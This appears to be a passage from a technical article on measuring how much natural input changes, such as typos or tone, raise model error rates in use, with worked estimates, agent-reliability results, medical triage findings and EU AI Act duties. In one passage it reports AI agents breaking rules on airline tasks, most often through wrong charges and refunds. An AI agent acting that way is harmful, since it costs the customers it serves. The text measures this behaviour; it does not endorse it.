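The two studies are compatible. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, which correlate more strongly because generally better models score higher on both artificial and natural changes. Taori and colleagues removed that effect and found little remaining correlation. Artificial damage can therefore help rank models, but it adds little to what their clean accuracy already predicts. Anyone estimating errors in use also needs to know the size of the drop in accuracy, and neither study shows that artificial and natural changes cause drops of the same size.

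Newer and larger image models still have this problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a frosted-glass blur lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, by 9.4%. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on datasets with controlled changes but were often less effective on real-world ones. For text, Taori and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk's finding that robustness to artificial changes in single words carried over only partly to natural ones. A tester with access to real messages should therefore test with typos that users actually made instead of randomly generated ones.

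### Estimating errors in use

When the changes come from ordinary use, an evaluator can estimate their effect in five steps:

1. List the changes that the model is likely to meet, preferably from a sample of real inputs.
2. Estimate what share of inputs contains each change. Engineers call the resulting description of real use an operational profile.
3. Measure accuracy under each change and average the results, weighted by those shares.
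4. Attach a cost to each kind of error.
5. Search separately for errors with severe consequences, however rare the changes that cause them.

A language model can help draft the list for the first step. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4o descriptions of six applications and a list of possible kinds of image damage, and asked it ten times for each application which kinds were relevant. The choices were stable, and they passed a check against short lists of obviously relevant and clearly implausible kinds. But the model could only choose from the list it received, so it could not add any kind of damage that the researchers had left out.

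If w_i is the share of inputs with change i, A_i the accuracy on them and A_0 the clean accuracy, then for N requests

$$A_{\text{use}}=\sum_i w_iA_i\qquad\qquad \text{extra errors}=N\sum_i w_i\,(A_0-A_i)$$

The shares must add up to 1, counting unchanged inputs as a category. Each input must fall into only one category, so messages with both typos and slang need their own category if they are common.

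Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 85% are clean and 15% contain typos. The model is right on 94% of the clean requests and 87% of those with typos. Its overall accuracy is 0.85 × 94% + 0.15 × 87%, or 92.95%. It therefore makes 7,050 errors a day, 1,050 more than the 6,000 you would expect from its accuracy on clean requests.

The right figure for this sum is the model's average accuracy across sets of typos, because each real message arrives with only one set. If the evaluator tried twenty sets on each question and the model got only 60% of questions right under all twenty, using that 60% would give 5,100 extra errors, nearly five times too many.

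The estimate is also uncertain. Suppose the 15% comes from a sample of 1,000 messages, and the 7-point gap from 1,000 test questions on which typos turned 90 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. With both sources of error included, the 95% interval runs from about 710 to 1,390 extra errors a day. Most of that width comes from the gap, so testing more questions would narrow it more than reading more messages. The estimate may also be biased, because people who make typos may ask different questions, in which case adding typos to the standard questions gives the wrong accuracy for them.

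Costs can change the picture much more than frequencies do. Suppose that some errors are severe, such as sending an urgent complaint to the wrong department, and that they occur on 0.1% of clean requests and 1% of requests with typos:

| Requests | Number a day | All errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85,000 | 5,100 | 85 |
| With typos | 15,000 | 1,950 | 150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,050 | 235 |
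| Implied by clean results | 100,000 | 6,000 | 100 |

Typos occur in 15% of requests but account for 64% of the severe errors. If a mild error has a weight of 1 and a severe one 100, the weighted daily total is 30,315 instead of the 15,900 expected from the clean results. That is 91% higher, although the number of errors is only 17.5% higher than expected.

Some errors are too serious to judge by an average failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the model causes fewer than one such error a day, an evaluator would need about 300,000 random requests without a failure, and the result would apply only to the distribution tested. It is more practical to search for natural changes that cause the specific error and, if there are any, add a safeguard or estimate how often they occur. Worst-case methods make sense here even without an attacker, provided the search stays within changes that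 users or software could really make.

### Earlier versions of the method

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, proposed nearly the same calculation. They divide the conditions of use into scenarios, estimate the average damage ρ̂_i that a model's answers cause in each, and add these up with weights α_i that sum to 1:

$$\hat\rho=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat\rho_i$$

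They call the separate values "key risk indicators". In their example, a car's vision system works in a city with regular fog and rain and faces a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign. The method treats attacks as one more scenario with its own weight. Keeping the indicators separate shows where the risk comes from. Because the method stores the result for each combination of image and change, a developer can change the weights later without running the model again.

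Their case study is less useful than the method, because it compares 20 image classifiers by prediction change and so leaves out repeated mistakes.

A bank or insurer may care about one decision rather than an average. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) uses random sampling to estimate the probability that a naturally occurring change in the input would alter a particular answer. Each input has its own distribution of changes. For example, a temperature sensor may be less precise in hot weather. An insurer could use the method to find rejected applications that would have been approved if their details were slightly different, and have a person review them.

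The distance to the nearest error can't replace this probability, because the boundary may curve around an input and the noise may be larger in one direction than another. On Scher and Trügler's two small datasets, ranking the answers by distance and ranking them by probability gave partly different orders.

They are too pessimistic in believing that their sampling method works only for inputs with few dimensions. Their reason is that nobody can explore the whole space around an image, but sampling doesn't require that, because the error of a sampled failure rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Describing which changes really occur is harder for images and text, though.

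### Results for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching for a flight and then changing a booking, so a small change in the request can alter everything that follows. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how 15 models behave in such tasks, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They excluded deliberate attacks and used twelve measures in four groups:

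| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar cost when a task runs again |
| Robustness | Success after rewording, tool failures or changes in data format |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly |

Robustness to rewording is the success rate on reworded tasks divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. The cap hides improvements and means that noise can only lower a model's score. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36. With so few runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but its expected score from five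 runs is 0.2.

Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The models attempted every task five times in the original wording and in five paraphrases, which allows a fair comparison between rewording and repetition. To imitate technical faults, the researchers made tool calls fail with 20% probability and changed the format of the data that the tools returned.

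Most models handled tool failures and format changes almost as well as normal conditions. Rewording hurt performance more, though how much varied widely between models. The latest models generally did somewhat better, but consistency remained low even for them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Their evidence is reasonably good for consistency but weaker for their combined score. Two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum for most models, which limited how much the combined score could rise. The airline results also rest on few tasks. If an agent solves 80% of them, the choice of tasks alone can give its score a standard error of almost 8 points.

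The airline benchmark also shows how faulty test items distort such measures. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident. Earlier researchers found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the benchmark's original 50 tasks. On the other 26, the agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their success better.

The safety score is 1 minus the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the average severity of its violations. An agent that commits moderate violations (severity 0.5) in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.98, as one that commits the most serious kind (severity 1) in 2%, so it helps to report probability and severity separately, as the paper does. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of the overall average, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. On the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds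 were the most common violation.

They recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone. A programmer can use an assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks, because the programmer checks its work. An equally unreliable agent would be unacceptable for issuing refunds without supervision.

### Results for patients' messages

Medicine offers a better comparison than most fields because researchers can ask physicians whether a rewording should change the answer. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 800 versions of clinical cases with changes to the patient's gender, the writing style or the format, along with answers from people and four language models to three treatment questions about each version. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases and compares models directly with physicians.

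Gourabathina and colleagues took 1,954 cases from four sources, including patients' posts on an online forum and summaries of cancer cases. GPT-4o rewrote them by swapping or removing the patient's gender, and for two of the sources it also made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Ten physicians and five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original case counted as the right answer.

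GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%. Rewriting the text in a colourful tone lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, lost 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but lost at most 3.6 points under any rewrite.

A colourful rewrite may also change the medical facts, for example by making pain sound worse. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, over all four kinds of rewrite:

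| | Visit | Test or referral | All three decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

The first row is weak evidence about physicians, because the researchers selected these cases for the stability of the physicians' advice. The other rows are good evidence that some models respond to tone or gender where physicians do not. Run-to-run noise is an unlikely explanation, since it would correct about as many answers as it spoiled, and each model's answer was already the majority of three runs. Unchanged advice doesn't prove that the rewrite was medically equivalent, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, because a yes-or-no decision can stay the same even if the case seems more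 or less urgent.

Most models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. A clinic should count needless and missed referrals separately, because a needless appointment wastes time and money, while failing to recommend a necessary one can delay treatment. The study can't be used to weight these errors, because GPT-4o wrote the changes in tone and nobody measured how often real patients write that way. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026, which may give more consistent answers.

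### What to report, and what the rules require

A claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and evidence that fits both, according to Pan and colleagues. For a gap under small changes, a report should state:

- what counts as an error, and which label the tester compared the answer with
- the kinds of change, their strength and the number of versions per item
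- how the tester checked that the changes kept the right answer the same
- clean accuracy, average accuracy and worst-case accuracy, with their uncertainty and the results of repeating the original inputs
- the estimated share of real inputs with each change, and where that estimate comes from
- which errors are severe, and what a separate search for them found
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools

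Testing at one strength of change is rarely enough. Galloway and colleagues compared two house-number classifiers with clean accuracies of 90% and 94%, and the 90% classifier got worse more gradually as the changes grew. Results at several strengths would show this kind of difference, and readers could pick the strength closest to their own conditions.

The exact version matters because the evidence goes out of date. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. They also warn that nobody can calculate a failure rate from incident reports without a record of how much people used the system. Fifty complaints about misread typos amount to one per 20 requests if people made 1,000 requests, but one per 20,000 if they made a million.

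The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people use it. The article deals with deliberately misleading inputs separately, under cybersecurity. The developer must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the stated accuracy, which would seem to include common typos if they noticeably lower that accuracy.

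The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Developers should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to them.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives more technical guidance on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network behaves correctly over a stated range of inputs. The standards bodies have been preparing a third part on statistical methods, which would be closer to the weighted estimates described here.
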